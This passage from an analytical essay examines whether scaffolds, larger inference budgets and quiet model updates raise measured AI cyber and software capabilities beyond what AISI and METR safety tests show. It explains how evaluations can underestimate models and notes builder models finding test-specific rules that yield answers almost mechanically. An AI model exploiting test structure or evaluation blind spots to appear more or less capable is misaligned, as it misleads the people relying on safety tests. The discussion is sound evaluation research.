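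### Compared with waiting for the next model

Instead of improving a released model, people could wait for a better one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, with a fixed scaffold and budget, the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 as of February 2026. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. METR's figures for software imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

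METR has not measured a gain of that size from any scaffold. Claude Code and Codex did not give a clearly longer time horizon than METR's own scaffolds, while new models have typically doubled it within a few months. In METR's 2024 experiment, the scaffold work added about a third as much as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The main counterexample is AISI's SWE-bench results for late 2024, when the best scaffolds added more than a new model generation did.

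A larger inference budget helps more than a scaffold does, and it adds to the gains from new models. AISI limited each cyber task to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks within that limit, and at all six without it. Newer models also benefit disproportionately from large budgets, so a safety test that uses the same small budget for every generation may underestimate the newest models the most.

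The developer can also improve a model without giving it a new name. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts at one and 3 of 10 at the other. No model had completed the second attack before. AISI does not say what changed, but the result means that safety test findings for one version may not apply to the next.

Even people who need downloadable models can realistically wait for a better one. AISI estimated in late 2025 that downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best closed models. This makes any single release less worrying, because an attacker who could gain a little by improving an old model might soon gain more by downloading a new one. The overall danger is no smaller, since the attacker can apply the same scaffold and budget to the new model.

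### Why a small average gain can still matter

If the larger budget makes only 8% of the tasks in a test newly possible and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rises little, but one of those tasks may be the one that matters. A small gain can also matter when it crosses a risk threshold. If a company adds safeguards only when a model passes half of its test tasks, a rise from 48% to 52% would trigger them. The 5% and 30% in AISI's illustration, which are for the same model, could also fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

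Small gains also add up when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps and the agent has one chance at each. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes the attack with probability 0.95^32, or 19%. If it succeeds 98% of the time, the probability is 52%. A gain of 3 percentage points per step more than doubles the chance of success. In practice, an agent can often retry a failed step, which makes the effect smaller.

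A null result from one team is weak evidence of what thousands of developers may find. METR tried a few techniques over a limited period. Suppose each of 100 teams has an independent 5% chance of finding a large improvement. Any one team will probably fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If that team publishes its method, others can copy it. Real teams often try similar ideas, so the chance would be lower, and it would be zero if no large improvement existed. But the jump on CORE-Bench was discovered only because an outside researcher had tried another scaffold.

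Models can now do much of this searching themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked stronger models to build scaffolds for GPT-5.4 mini, using 195 sample questions about what characters in a story know and want. The best scaffold raised its average score on four tests from 0.49 to 0.91, and scaffolds from every builder model helped. Most of the gain came from ordinary code that did part of the reasoning, rules specific to each test, and strict answer formats. On one of the tests, the builders found rules that gave the answers almost mechanically. The gain therefore reflects the structure of these tests more than any hidden ability in GPT-5.4 mini. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started out stronger, gained less.

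More searching will also produce more false discoveries, so a fair estimate of what outsiders can add requires both a wide search and a final test on new tasks. Official testers often can't search that widely. AISI says it may underestimate what models can do because it often has no access to fine-tuning, does not use the largest possible inference budgets and does not always build scaffolds for particular tasks.
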